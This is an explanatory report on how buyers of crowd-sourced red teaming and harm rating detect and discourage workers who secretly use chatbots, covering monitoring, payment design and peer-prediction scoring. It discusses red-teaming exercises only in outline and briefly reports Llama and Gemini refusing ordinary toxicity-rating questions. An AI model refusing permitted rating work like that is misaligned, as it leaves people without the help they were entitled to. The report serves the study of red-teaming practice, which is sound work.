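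Most buyers who take precautions rely on the simplest ones. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed researchers, 31 of whom had taken precautions and still noticed AI-written answers. About two thirds of the 31 had used warnings, a third had blocked pasting and a fifth had added CAPTCHAs, which are puzzles for screening out bots. The figures leave out researchers whose precautions worked so well that they noticed no AI-written answers, so the survey doesn't show that the precautions failed.

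### Who judges the work

Workers may also be more willing to use a chatbot when they know that a chatbot will judge their work. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 Prolific workers to write captions for 20 pictures in November 2024. A caption earned a $1 bonus if it ranked in the top 30 percent for its picture. The researchers told half the workers that a person would judge the captions and the other half that ChatGPT would. They did not ban AI or block pasting.

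Workers pasted text into 10.4 percent of captions when they expected a human judge and 20.1 percent when they expected ChatGPT. This difference is less certain than one would expect from the number of captions, because 26 people pasted text into at least 18 of their 20 captions each. They account for at least 468 of the roughly 640 captions with pasted text, so the difference depends heavily on how chance divided them between the groups. The pasted text also may not have come from a chatbot.

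If the effect is real, buyers who use AI to judge attacks may be encouraging workers to use AI to write them. But grading every caption with ChatGPT cost only $11.67 plus a day of programming, while three graduate students charged $6,480. A buyer could use a model for most of the judging and tell workers, truthfully, that a person will read a random sample.

Almog and colleagues also tested whether paying workers would help reveal model use. When asked directly whether they had used a tool like ChatGPT, 13 workers said yes. The researchers then offered workers $1 for correctly predicting whether detection software would flag any of their captions, and 29 predicted that it would. Thirteen of these 29 had never pasted anything, so their predictions may reflect model use that didn't appear in the paste log. But someone who hadn't used a model might also predict a flag, since a person who writes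 in a formal style could reasonably expect a false alarm.

### Monitoring and its errors

Prolific now builds much of the monitoring into its platform. According to its *Authenticity checks*, the check for AI-written answers, introduced in May 2025, tracks more than 15 behaviors, including pasting and switching between browser tabs. A separate check for AI agents followed in February 2026. Banks (2025) explains in *Balancing transparency and security in authenticity detection* that the company also runs a broader quality system that combines more than 50 signals. In *What are authenticity checks?*, Prolific tells workers that the checks look at how they complete a study, not their opinions or wording.

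A check that detects pasting and tab switching isn't well suited to red teaming. Prolific advises against using it on tasks that require outside research, because honest workers would trigger it. A red teamer might look up a slang term, check whether a dangerous instruction is accurate, or paste in a long document to confuse the target model, and any of these could look like chatbot use. Prolific also advises against using the agent check when participants need accessibility tools.

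The agent check made no errors in its published trial, but the trial was small. As Retraction Watch reports, the 125 AI responses came from five systems that each took the survey 25 times, so the trial doesn't show how the check handles other kinds of agents. With only 124 human responses, the check could still wrongly flag as many as about 2.4 percent of honest workers.

The consequences of a false flag for a worker depend on the buyer. Prolific says that signs of AI use can justify leaving someone out of the analysis but aren't in themselves grounds for rejecting their work. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 44 researchers had noticed AI-written answers, and seven of them had withheld payment.

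*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) describes unusually strict monitoring. Participants had to work in full-screen mode, and the software ended the session after six warnings. They had to pass a check that they had read the AI policy, and they couldn't paste into the text boxes during the brainstorming phase. One person hardly paused or corrected anything. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was a confident writer or someone copying from another device, so they paid the person and left the work out of the study. A red-teaming buyer could do the same with suspicious attacks. This would cost more than rejecting them, but workers who were wrongly suspected would still be paid.

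### Assigned topics and roles

*STAR*, the Google DeepMind project that gives workers randomly combined instructions, is the most detailed test of assigned topics. For the project, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot in January 2024. Weidinger and colleagues let workers choose the topic of each conversation or take a suggestion from a list.

The researchers compared samples of up to 4,000 conversations from *STAR*, from Anthropic's 2022 collection and from a public red-teaming event at the DEF CON hacker conference. They embedded each conversation and sorted the embeddings into 20 clusters. *STAR*'s most common clusters concerned gender and racial bias, which the instructions had specified. The other two exercises had looser instructions, and their conversations clustered around subjects that the organizers hadn't prioritized, such as help with crimes or the chatbot's training.

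Assigned topics therefore gave the buyer more control, but the data don't show that they produced more variety. The measure used in the attacker-training experiments, based on the sum of the clusters' squared shares, gives the equivalent of 7.4 equally common clusters for *STAR*, 8.3 for Anthropic and 10.3 for DEF CON. *STAR* deliberately concentrated on two kinds of harm, so its lower figure isn't a failure. The clusters also reflect subjects and the chatbot's replies, so they are a poor measure of how many attack families the workers tried. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that they compared existing collections rather than varying the instructions in a controlled experiment.

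Random instructions might make chatbot-written attacks more varied, because workers would paste different instructions into the chatbot, but they wouldn't prevent the pasting. *STAR* reduced one motive for it by paying workers at least a local living wage for their time, so they gained nothing by rushing. Red teaming took 1,614 hours, or about 12 minutes per conversation.

Workers lose some freedom under this system. Anthropic's crowd workers could choose subjects they found bearable, while a *STAR* worker might have to provoke the model into expressing hatred against a particular group. *STAR* gave workers breaks and let them opt out of tasks. *STAR* also warns that detailed instructions may make it harder for specialists to use their expertise, and suggests offering them the instructions as inspiration.

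### Limits on prolific workers and repeated attacks

A cap on each worker's contributions can cut off a productive attacker too early. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest of the same name that avoided this problem. Participants tried to make image generators produce harmful pictures from innocent-looking prompts. In the first round, which ran from July to October 2023, 88 volunteers submitted 1,518 pairs of prompts and images, and one person submitted 566 of these.

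The organizers kept everything this person sent but included only 147 of the person's pairs, chosen at random, in each analysis. They repeated the analysis ten times with different samples. This lowered the person's share of the analyzed data from about 37 percent to about 13 percent. The buyer keeps every discovery and the worker loses nothing, but the buyer saves no money if it pays for each submission.

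The organizers also saved every prompt that participants tried, including those they didn't submit. The same person tried about 7,161 prompts, well over half of all attempts. A buyer who sees only submitted attacks can't calculate a success rate or tell a lucky guess from the last of a thousand variations. Saved attempts could also help reveal chatbot use, since a worker who develops an idea by hand usually leaves half-finished versions, although one who plans carefully on paper would not.

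Removing exact duplicates is easy. The 1,518 pairs in *Adversarial Nibbler* contained about 1,240 different prompts, because some participants submitted several images for the same prompt. Near-duplicates are harder, because similar wording is a poor guide to whether two attacks use the same trick. In Microsoft's email contest, a filter blocked close paraphrases of earlier attacks, so participants at least knew immediately that they needed something different. If a buyer removes near-duplicates only after the work is done, an honest worker can lose payment because someone else had already submitted the same idea from a chatbot.

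### Checking that an attack worked

If the conversation takes place on the buyer's own website, the log records the target model's replies, so a worker can't invent a success. If workers send in their own transcripts, the buyer can rerun the attacks, which would expose fabrications like the fake debugger output someone sent to the curl project.

A target model can give different replies to the same prompt, so an attack that exposed a real failure may not work when the buyer reruns it. Suppose an attack works on 20 percent of attempts. The chance that it fails three reruns in a row is 0.8³, or about 51 percent, so a buyer who requires one success in three reruns would reject about half of such attacks. With ten reruns, the buyer would reject about 11 percent. Reruns should also use the version of the model that the worker attacked, because the developer may have fixed the failure since then.

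People may be generous when judging their own successes, so separate raters can judge the replies instead. In *Adversarial Nibbler*, participants labeled 407 of their images as showing stereotypes or bias. Five professional raters then examined each submission. At least one rater saw stereotypes or bias in 150 images, but at least three agreed in only 3.

Exaggeration by participants may not explain all of this. Quaye and colleagues think that people's backgrounds strongly influence what they consider a stereotype, and note that the 14 raters were probably much less diverse than the participants. Someone who recognized a stereotype about their own country could have submitted a real failure that none of the raters understood.

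*STAR* tried to solve this problem by having members of the targeted group rate attacks on that group. These raters judged that the chatbot had broken the rule in 45 percent of cases. The paper gives the figure for outsiders as 30 percent in one place and 39 percent in another, so the size of the difference is unclear. The difference was statistically significant for hate speech but not for stereotypes. Members who wrote attacks on their own group were no more successful than outsiders.

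Matching raters to demographic groups requires workers to disclose personal information such as race and gender, and to read abuse aimed at people like themselves. It also takes a lot of time. *STAR*'s raters spent 1,622 hours, slightly more than the attackers did. Agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50 on the full scale, even with written reasons and a third rater for strong disagreements. Some raters disagreed about whether a fictional story could break a rule, which clearer instructions might have settled.

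### Known test items

Buyers can check raters by mixing in items that already have an agreed answer. In *Adversarial Nibbler*, these items made up 10 percent of what each rater saw. Raters matched the agreed answer for 92 percent of the images and 82 percent of the prompts. Every rater met the organizers' target of at least 85 percent on images. One rater scored below 75 percent on prompts, but the organizers read the answers and concluded that this person was working carefully and often felt unsure. They kept the ratings, which an automatic rule might have thrown out.

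Such a rule could remove accurate raters by chance. If the 14 raters shared the work equally, each saw about 54 known items. A rater who is right 90 percent of the time would have about a 9 percent chance of scoring below 85 percent on those items. If all 14 raters were that good, the rule would still remove about one of them on average.

Test items with known answers are good at catching raters who click at random but not raters who copy from a capable chatbot. Organizers tend to choose items with clear answers, which a chatbot is most likely to get right. A better test would include items that people reliably judge correctly and popular chatbots get wrong. A rater who repeatedly made the same unusual mistakes as one chatbot would deserve a closer look, though a single wrong answer would prove nothing. The buyer would have to replace these items as the chatbots improved.

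### Vetted experts and supplied assistants

For some subjects, raters' specialist knowledge matters more than the size of the crowd. *STAR* gave conversations about medicine to medical professionals and those about public affairs to fact-checkers. This addresses the problem of raters who score replies they don't understand, but the project didn't measure how much the experts' ratings differed from other people's.

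Vetted workers may still use AI, and Mercor has to check its specialists for it. One researcher surveyed by Velutharambath and colleagues prefers to use a small in-house group and check its answers at random. Such a group is easier to supervise, but it includes people from fewer backgrounds, and workers who can't join it lose the income.

A buyer can also accept that workers will use a model, and give them one. Of 120 researchers who answered a question about this in the same survey, 61 described situations in which some AI help would be acceptable, such as polishing the language of a worker's own opinion. Only 14 said it never was. Some help is plainly harmless, as when one worker in the caption experiment asked ChatGPT why a woman photographing a cupcake was using a white umbrella.

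A buyer who provides an assistant and logs its use can tell the assistant's words from the worker's, but only if workers use it instead of their own chatbot. Attackers would have a reason to switch if the buyer had set up the assistant not to refuse their requests. Raters would have less reason, since refusals hinder them less. No trial has tested whether either group would switch.

Logging creates a particular privacy problem in red teaming because workers must write things that could embarrass or endanger them if published. *STAR* promised its workers that nobody would attribute their words to them. That promise would be harder to keep if the buyer recorded every keystroke under a worker's account, including insults the worker typed and then deleted. Recording only the messages between the worker, the supplied assistant and the target model would collect much less, but it would miss a second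 chatbot open on the worker's phone.

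## What the theory of payment and scoring implies

Bans and obstacles make using a chatbot riskier or less convenient. A buyer can also change what workers gain from using one by changing how it pays for attacks and scores ratings. The evidence on this comes from economic theory, simulations, and experiments with crowd workers who proofread articles or labeled data, not from red teaming.

### When undisclosed use pays

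Suppose a worker can save time worth *v* by secretly using a chatbot. The buyer would notice with probability *d*, and the worker would then lose *L*, mostly in future work. If the worker cares only about money, secret use pays when

*v* > *d* × *L*.

Saving 20 minutes is worth $6.67 to someone who earns $20 an hour. A 1.7 percent chance of detection is enough to deter a person who would lose $400 of future work if caught, but it takes a 17 percent chance if they would lose only $40.

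The formula predicts more chatbot use on short or insecure projects, where workers have little future work to lose, and toward the end of long projects. A worker who starts with $400 of work ahead has only $40 left after finishing nine tenths of it, so the buyer would need to be ten times as likely to catch them to deter chatbot use. Losing a job also costs less if the worker can find another. If they could earn $15 an hour elsewhere, losing 20 hours of work at $20 an hour would cost them $100 instead of $400, and the chance of detection needed to deter them would rise from 1.7 to 6.7 percent.

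False accusations weaken deterrence because honest workers also risk dismissal, so workers are deterred only by the extra risk that comes from using a chatbot. A detector that flags 80 percent of chatbot users and 5 percent of other workers adds 75 percentage points to the risk. One that flags only 12 percent of users, with the same false-positive rate, adds 7 points. With $40 at stake, those 7 points cost a chatbot user $2.80 on average, which is less than the $6.67 they save. The buyer could make the penalty harsher, but if a flag costs a worker $400, each check costs an honest worker $20 on average. That is three times what they earn in 20 minutes, so many would sensibly leave.

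Workers also have to guess how likely the buyer is to notice. On Prolific, researchers paid for nearly all the submissions that Sehgal and colleagues traced to ChatGPT. A worker who knew this would estimate the risk as close to zero.

An experiment from before chatbots shows that such guesses affect how hard people work. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) had 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers proofread articles containing 20 inserted typos for a base pay of 50 cents. They told some workers that finding one typo would guarantee this pay, and made the others no such promise. Among workers with no bonus, those with the guarantee found 1.5 fewer typos on average than those without it. The researchers think workers normally try harder because they fear rejection. A buyer who promises to pay everyone, so that false accusations do no harm, may therefore get less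 effort from workers.

### What each form of payment encourages

A buyer usually can't see how much effort a worker puts in. The standard response is to pay for outcomes, as Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026) describe in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*. They also warn that the mathematically best contracts can be opaque and brittle, which is one reason to study simpler ones. A buyer of red teaming has several simple options, and each tempts workers to take a different shortcut.

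| Payment for | Workers earn more by | Shortcut with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Each task | Finishing more tasks | Pasting in the first usable answer |
| Each hour | Reporting more hours | Letting the chatbot work and reporting the usual time |
| Each successful attack | Getting more attacks past the judge | Rewording an attack that already worked |
| Each new, verified finding | Being first with something reviewers accept | Submitting many unchecked guesses |

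Pay per task already led some of Anthropic's workers to use templates in 2022. Under hourly pay, workers who report their time honestly gain nothing by rushing, but they also earn nothing extra for a good idea. Workers who report false hours can still benefit from rushing, because they can use the saved time for something else.

Paying workers per success rewards an automated judge's mistakes as well as real failures. If the judge wrongly flags 5 percent of acceptable replies, a worker who submits 100 variants of a harmless request can expect about five to be counted as successes. At $2 per success, that pays $10 for perhaps a few minutes of work using a chatbot.

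Paying only for new findings is the one option in the table that makes homogenization costly for workers. In bug bounties, only the first person to report a bug gets the reward, as *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) notes. If ten red teamers submit the same idea from a chatbot and each is equally likely to be first, a $50 reward is worth $5 to each of them on average, compared with the full $50 for an idea that only one person has.

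This rule favors speed, which helps workers who use chatbots, and it pays nothing to workers who spend hours on a duplicate. Someone also has to decide whether each finding is real and new. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) examined 9,942 bug bounty reports from 316 programs and found that nearly identical reports could get different verdicts, and that people with better reputations did slightly better. These decisions would be harder for a red-teaming buyer, because two attacks can belong to the same family without sharing any wording.

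Paying only for verified findings doesn't keep out worthless submissions either, as curl's bounty showed. Suppose someone can write a report in five minutes with a chatbot, and each report has a 1 percent chance of earning $500. They would earn an average of $5 per report, or $60 an hour, even though 99 of every 100 reports would waste the reviewers' time.

### Rules that make submitting costly

Bug bounty platforms have responded with rules that make reports harder to submit. Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026) describe several in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*. Immunefi limits new researchers to one report a day until one of their reports earns a reward. Cantina requires a deposit, which it keeps if the report is spam and returns if the report is rejected but was made in good faith. GitHub requires a working demonstration of the bug.

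In the example above, a deposit of just over $5 would make the guesses unprofitable if the platform kept it whenever a guess failed. An honest researcher would usually get the deposit back, but might not be able to afford it.

Oyama and colleagues used a mathematical model to test whether such rules help the companies that receive the reports. In the model, researchers and criminals race to find serious bugs. The rules impose a cost on researchers, who leave if they don't expect to earn enough to cover it. Criminals don't use the platform, so the rules don't apply to them.

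In the main example, stricter rules reduce the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. Those who remain search harder, but the published figures imply that total search effort still falls by about 60 percent. If reading reports cost the company nothing, its total costs would rise by 9 percent because criminals would find more of the bugs first. The company benefits only if reading reports is expensive enough for the savings to outweigh this damage.

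Oyama and colleagues assume that the company keeps its reward fixed. With their main figures, a company that keeps adjusting its reward never benefits from the rules, because it can reduce the number of reports by paying less. The model also doesn't distinguish good reports from AI-written spam, so it may undervalue rules that mostly keep out spam. Still, the main risk it describes also applies to red teaming. A rule that drives away skilled red teamers leaves more failures to be found by people who misuse the chatbot after its release, and they won't have paid a deposit either.

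### Bonuses for accurate work

A buyer can also pay everyone a base rate and add a bonus for good work. In the proofreading experiment, some workers could earn an extra $1 by finding 75 percent of the typos that other workers found. When their base pay wasn't guaranteed, they found 1.3 more typos on average than workers with no bonus. Paying everyone the extra dollar worked about as well, but cost $1.50 per worker instead of 97 cents.

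In a follow-up, a 5-cent bonus had little or no effect. Workers also did much better when the target was 25 percent of the typos others found than when it was five typos, although the two targets were nearly the same. They didn't know how many typos there were, so they may have thought the percentage target was harder.

Bonuses also helped when workers had to spot differences between pictures. They made no clear difference when workers transcribed accented speech, and at most a small one when they read handwriting. In the speech and handwriting tasks, workers who spent more time didn't do noticeably better. Ho and colleagues therefore suggest first running a small trial at fixed pay to see whether extra time improves the work. If it doesn't, a bonus probably won't either.

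Such a bonus may now make secret chatbot use more attractive. In 2015, workers had to read more carefully to find more typos, but a worker can now paste the article into a chatbot and collect the bonus. The buyer still gets a well-proofread article, which may be all it wants. But a buyer that wants a person's opinion on a harmful reply gains nothing by paying a bonus for a chatbot's answer.

A second scheme rewards workers for admitting that they don't know. In *Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014), workers answer questions that have definite answers and can skip any of them. The buyer already knows a few of the answers, but the workers don't know which. In one example, the buyer knows three answers and the bonus starts at 10 cents. On those three questions, the bonus doubles with each correct answer, stays the same for each skip, and falls to zero if any answer is wrong.

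If a worker thinks an answer has probability *p* of being right, giving it multiplies their expected bonus by 2*p*, while skipping leaves it unchanged. Answering therefore raises the expected bonus only if *p* is above one half. The buyer can set a different threshold *T* by multiplying the bonus by 1/*T* for each correct answer. Shah and Zhou proved that this is the only rule that encourages workers to skip exactly when their confidence is below *T* and also pays the minimum to anyone whose attempted answers are all wrong. In this example, someone who guesses on yes-or-no questions would earn 10 cents on average. They would average 40 cents under a scheme that divided the same maximum of 80 cents equally among the three questions.

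The researchers tested the rule on Mechanical Turk in nine tasks, with 35 workers each. Workers paid under the rule made far fewer mistakes on the questions they attempted than workers paid a fixed amount per correct answer. When the researchers combined several workers' answers by majority vote, the error rate often fell by half or more, for the same cost or less. They call these results preliminary because the workers had little time to get used to the rule.

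A skip option would suit some red-teaming questions, such as whether instructions for making a poison would work. Raters who know no chemistry could skip them instead of making up a number. But the rule doesn't discourage copying from a chatbot. If a careful worker is right 80 percent of the time and a chatbot 95 percent, the worker earns an average of 41 cents (80 × 0.8³) by answering alone and 69 cents by copying.

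### Why accuracy pay fails as chatbots improve

Even when a worker can improve on a chatbot's answers, doing so may not be worth the effort. Suppose checking an answer takes effort the worker values at 50 cents and always reveals a mistake if there is one. If the chatbot is wrong 10 percent of the time, checking changes one answer in ten, so the buyer has to pay at least $5 per correct answer to make checking worthwhile. If the chatbot is wrong 1 percent of the time, the buyer has to pay at least $50.

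In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) build on a 2025 result by Bastani and Cachon. They prove that, under their assumptions, the payment needed to sustain effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. This holds not just for paying per answer but for any scheme based only on workers' accuracy, including those that check a random sample or compare workers with each other.

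One solution is to show workers some answers that the buyer knows are wrong, and pay a bonus for correcting them. If 5 percent of the answers are such traps, a $10 bonus makes checking worthwhile for a worker who values the effort at 50 cents per answer, however good the AI is. The buyer pays about 50 cents per answer in bonuses on average, because most answers carry no bonus.

To plant the mistakes, the buyer must supply the AI. If workers secretly use their own chatbot, they will see its answers instead, and the buyer can only look for items that popular chatbots get wrong. Yin and colleagues consider this a weaker option because such items may not be typical. They tested their approach on real survey and protein data, but with simulated workers who responded to the bonus exactly as the theory assumes.

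### Scoring without an answer key

For many harm ratings, the buyer has no correct answers to check the ratings against. Peer prediction tries to solve this by comparing workers' ratings with each other. The simplest version pays two raters when they agree, but they can then earn the maximum by both calling every reply harmless.

Better versions correct for the agreement that would occur anyway. They take how often two workers' ratings of the same reply match and subtract how often their ratings of different replies match. Workers who always say "harmless" match every time in both cases, so they score zero. If two honest raters each call half the replies harmful and agree on 80 percent of all replies, their ratings of different replies would match 50 percent of the time, so they score 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

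Subtracting the agreement rate on different replies doesn't help if both raters copy the same chatbot. If the chatbot also calls half the replies harmful, the two copiers always agree when they rate the same reply and agree 50 percent of the time when they rate different ones. Their score is 1 - 0.5 = 0.5, so the scheme pays them more than the honest raters.

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) described this weakness in peer grading, where students could coordinate by looking only at an essay's length or grammar. When workers share an easy signal like this, no general scheme that relies only on their reports can guarantee that honest work pays best. In experiments with people, participants answered honestly in some studies and coordinated on useless answers in another.

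Gao and colleagues preferred spot checks, in which a trusted person rates a random sample. The buyer pays workers for agreeing with that person on the sample and pays a fixed amount for everything else. This needed fewer trusted ratings than combining spot checks with peer prediction, under a condition that every suitable peer prediction scheme they knew of met.

Spot checks are also less effective when raters can use a good chatbot. Suppose careful raters agree with the trusted person on 85 percent of replies, a chatbot agrees on 80 percent, and careful reading takes an extra minute, worth 33 cents. A buyer who checks one rating in ten would have to pay about $67 per match to make careful reading worthwhile. Spot checks also reward raters for guessing what the trusted person thinks, so they are unsuitable if the buyer wants to know how opinions differ.

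### Agreement that a model can't explain

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose the most directly relevant scheme in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*. The buyer has a language model rate the same items as the workers, then groups the items by the model's answer. Within each group, workers get credit only for agreement with each other that the model's answer doesn't explain.

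To score a worker, the buyer picks an item the worker rated and a random second worker who also rated it. If their ratings agree, the first worker gains one point. The buyer then picks another item that the second worker rated and to which the model gave the same answer as for the first item. If the first worker's rating of the first item matches the second worker's rating of this other item, the first worker loses one point. The buyer repeats this for every item the first worker rated, averages the results across items with the same model answer, and weights each average by how often the model gave that answer.

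Among the replies that the model calls harmful, two honest raters each call 70 percent harmful, and 60 percent get that label from both. Both therefore call 20 percent harmless, so they agree on 80 percent. If each rater labeled a different reply, they would both say "harmful" 49 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both say "harmless" 9 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so they would agree 58 percent of the time. Each rater's score on these replies is 0.80 − 0.58, or 0.22.

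A worker who copies the model calls all these replies harmful. The copier agrees with an honest rater 70 percent of the time on the same reply and 70 percent of the time on different replies, so scores zero. Two copiers agree every time in both comparisons and also score zero. A worker who copies a random half of their answers and rates the rest honestly scores 0.11 against an honest rater.

For questions with more than two options, the scheme first estimates from the data which answers tend to occur together. On a five-point scale, for example, it might count a 4 and a 5 as agreement.

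### What the scheme assumes

The scheme treats careful human judgment as the standard. It also assumes that the items are similar and that workers are interchangeable, although real raters often differ by background.

The strongest guarantee is that no way of using a chatbot can score noticeably higher than honest work. It requires that, once the buyer knows its own model's rating, a rating that a worker copies from a chatbot adds almost no information about the correct answer or about another copier's rating.

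A weaker condition is enough to deter simple copying. After allowing for the model's answers, two honest workers' answers must have more in common than two copiers' answers do, and more than a copier's and an honest worker's do. Honest work then scores higher than copying some answers, guessing some and rating the rest honestly. But the guarantee doesn't cover workers who combine their own opinion with the model's.

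Zhang and colleagues tested these conditions with five language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The strong condition failed, since even two separate runs of the same model had more in common than a third run could explain. The weaker condition held in almost every case when the copiers and the buyer used the same model. The exception was GPT-4 on a set of preference ratings, where two GPT-4 runs had more in common than two people did.

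### Results with simulated copiers

The researchers used two sets of human ratings. In the first, Mechanical Turk workers judged whether 3,459 comments on political news were hateful, offensive or toxic. Five workers rated each comment, and each worker rated 73 comments on average. In the second, Prolific workers and experts compared 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers on a five-point scale.

Nobody knew which of these workers had used a chatbot, so the researchers treated the original ratings as honest and replaced some workers with simulated cheaters. Some cheaters copied a language model on every item, some answered at random, and some mostly gave the most common answer. Each group made up at most 20 percent of the workers.

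The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen honest worker scored higher than a randomly chosen cheater when the copiers used GPT-4. Guessing would give 0.5. Error estimation is a standard statistical method that estimates each worker's reliability and the correct answers together.

| Ratings | Simple agreement | Error estimation | Ordinary peer prediction | Zhang and colleagues' scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
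| Hateful | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensive | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Preferred answer | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The new scheme did only slightly better than ordinary peer prediction on the three kinds of harm rating. Its advantage was larger on the preference ratings, and in mixtures of cheaters that were difficult for the other methods. In the worst tenth of trials on the preference ratings, ordinary peer prediction scored 0.43 or less, meaning that cheaters usually outscored honest workers. The cutoff for the new scheme's worst tenth was 0.77.

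The new scheme didn't always score highest. When copiers used GPT-3.5 on the preference ratings, it scored 0.91 and error estimation scored 0.96. On toxicity, it scored only 0.78 against GPT-3.5, though this was the best result of any method. The older methods also work well when there are few copiers or each uses a different model, because the copiers' answers then differ from most other workers' answers.

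The buyer doesn't always need the model's answer to every item, since answers to half of them were enough to beat ordinary peer prediction in all but one of the cases tested. Llama and Gemini refused to answer any of the toxicity questions, so refusals can sometimes also prevent workers from copying harm ratings, at least with the versions available then.

These results are probably better than a buyer would get in practice. In the main tests, the buyer used the same model as the copiers, and all five models are now old. Newer chatbots may resemble people more closely, which would leave less human agreement for the scheme to detect. Even a score of 0.85 means a cheater outscores an honest worker in 15 percent of pairs, so the scheme's scores would be a poor basis for dismissing anyone.

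### Using the scheme for harm ratings

This scheme suits some red teaming well, because raters often choose from fixed options and several people may rate the same reply. Each worker also needs to rate enough replies for honest raters to outscore copiers reliably. In the example with a score of 0.22, if the buyer makes one pair of comparisons per reply and each worker rates only ten replies, a copier would outscore an honest rater roughly one time in five. With 73 replies each, that would happen less than 2 percent of the time.

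The buyer also needs a model close to the one that workers copy. Suppose the copiers use another chatbot, which calls only 80 percent of these replies harmful. Two copiers still agree whenever they label the same reply, but their labels for two different replies match only 68 percent of the time. They score 0.32, more than the honest raters' 0.22. Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating the score with each likely model and keeping the lowest score. This method worked best in a test where copiers used one of two models and the buyer had answers from both, but it can't account for a model the buyer hasn't thought of.

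Workers who combine their own judgment with a chatbot's are a bigger problem. The researchers give an example in which honest raters can score 0.28, while two raters who label a reply harmful whenever either they or their chatbot rates it harmful score 0.32. A rater who reads a reply, checks a chatbot's rating and sometimes changes their mind is doing something similar, although the researchers regard such strategies as complex and impractical. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, workers who saw a model's suggestions spent longer on excerpts, but their answers still moved toward the suggestions. Mixing may therefore be common among conscientious workers.

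An unusual but honest opinion can also look like cheating. If one rater recognizes insults against their own group that other raters miss, their ratings may differ from everyone else's and score close to zero. A buyer could compare raters only with others from the same group, but it would need several raters from each group.

Zhang and colleagues tested the scheme as a way to identify cheaters and didn't pay anyone according to it. If careful reading costs an extra 33 cents per rating and everyone else is honest, a buyer would have to pay at least $1.52 per point for an honest score of 0.22 to cover that cost. Honest raters score zero when compared with copiers, so if a third of the crowd copies, their average falls to about 0.15 and the necessary rate rises to $2.27. If everyone else copies, honest work earns no bonus, however high the rate.

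### Why it doesn't suit attacks

Peer prediction works poorly for attacks because it rewards predictability. If nineteen red teamers pose as screenwriters and one invents a trick nobody else has considered, the new attack would get the lowest score because only the other nineteen help predict one another, even though the new attack is the one the buyer most wants.

Researchers have extended the idea to free text, but only where people answer the same question. Zhang and colleagues tried it on reviews of 500 scientific papers. They used GPT-4 to convert each review into 19 scores for whether it praised or criticized things such as the paper's novelty. They then removed whatever a review had in common with a model-written one before comparing it with other people's. This identified simulated cheaters better than comparing the reviews directly, although Zhang and colleagues saw a lot of room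 for improvement.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score an answer by how much it helps a language model predict another answer. If the model gives the second answer a probability of 10 percent before reading the first and 40 percent after, the first answer scores log(0.4/0.1), or about 1.4. They used these scores to evaluate and train language models, not to pay workers.

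A buyer could try something similar on the written reasons raters give for their harm ratings, since those raters have all read the same conversation. But two explanations pasted from the same chatbot would predict each other very well, so the buyer would first have to subtract whatever a chatbot's explanation could predict.
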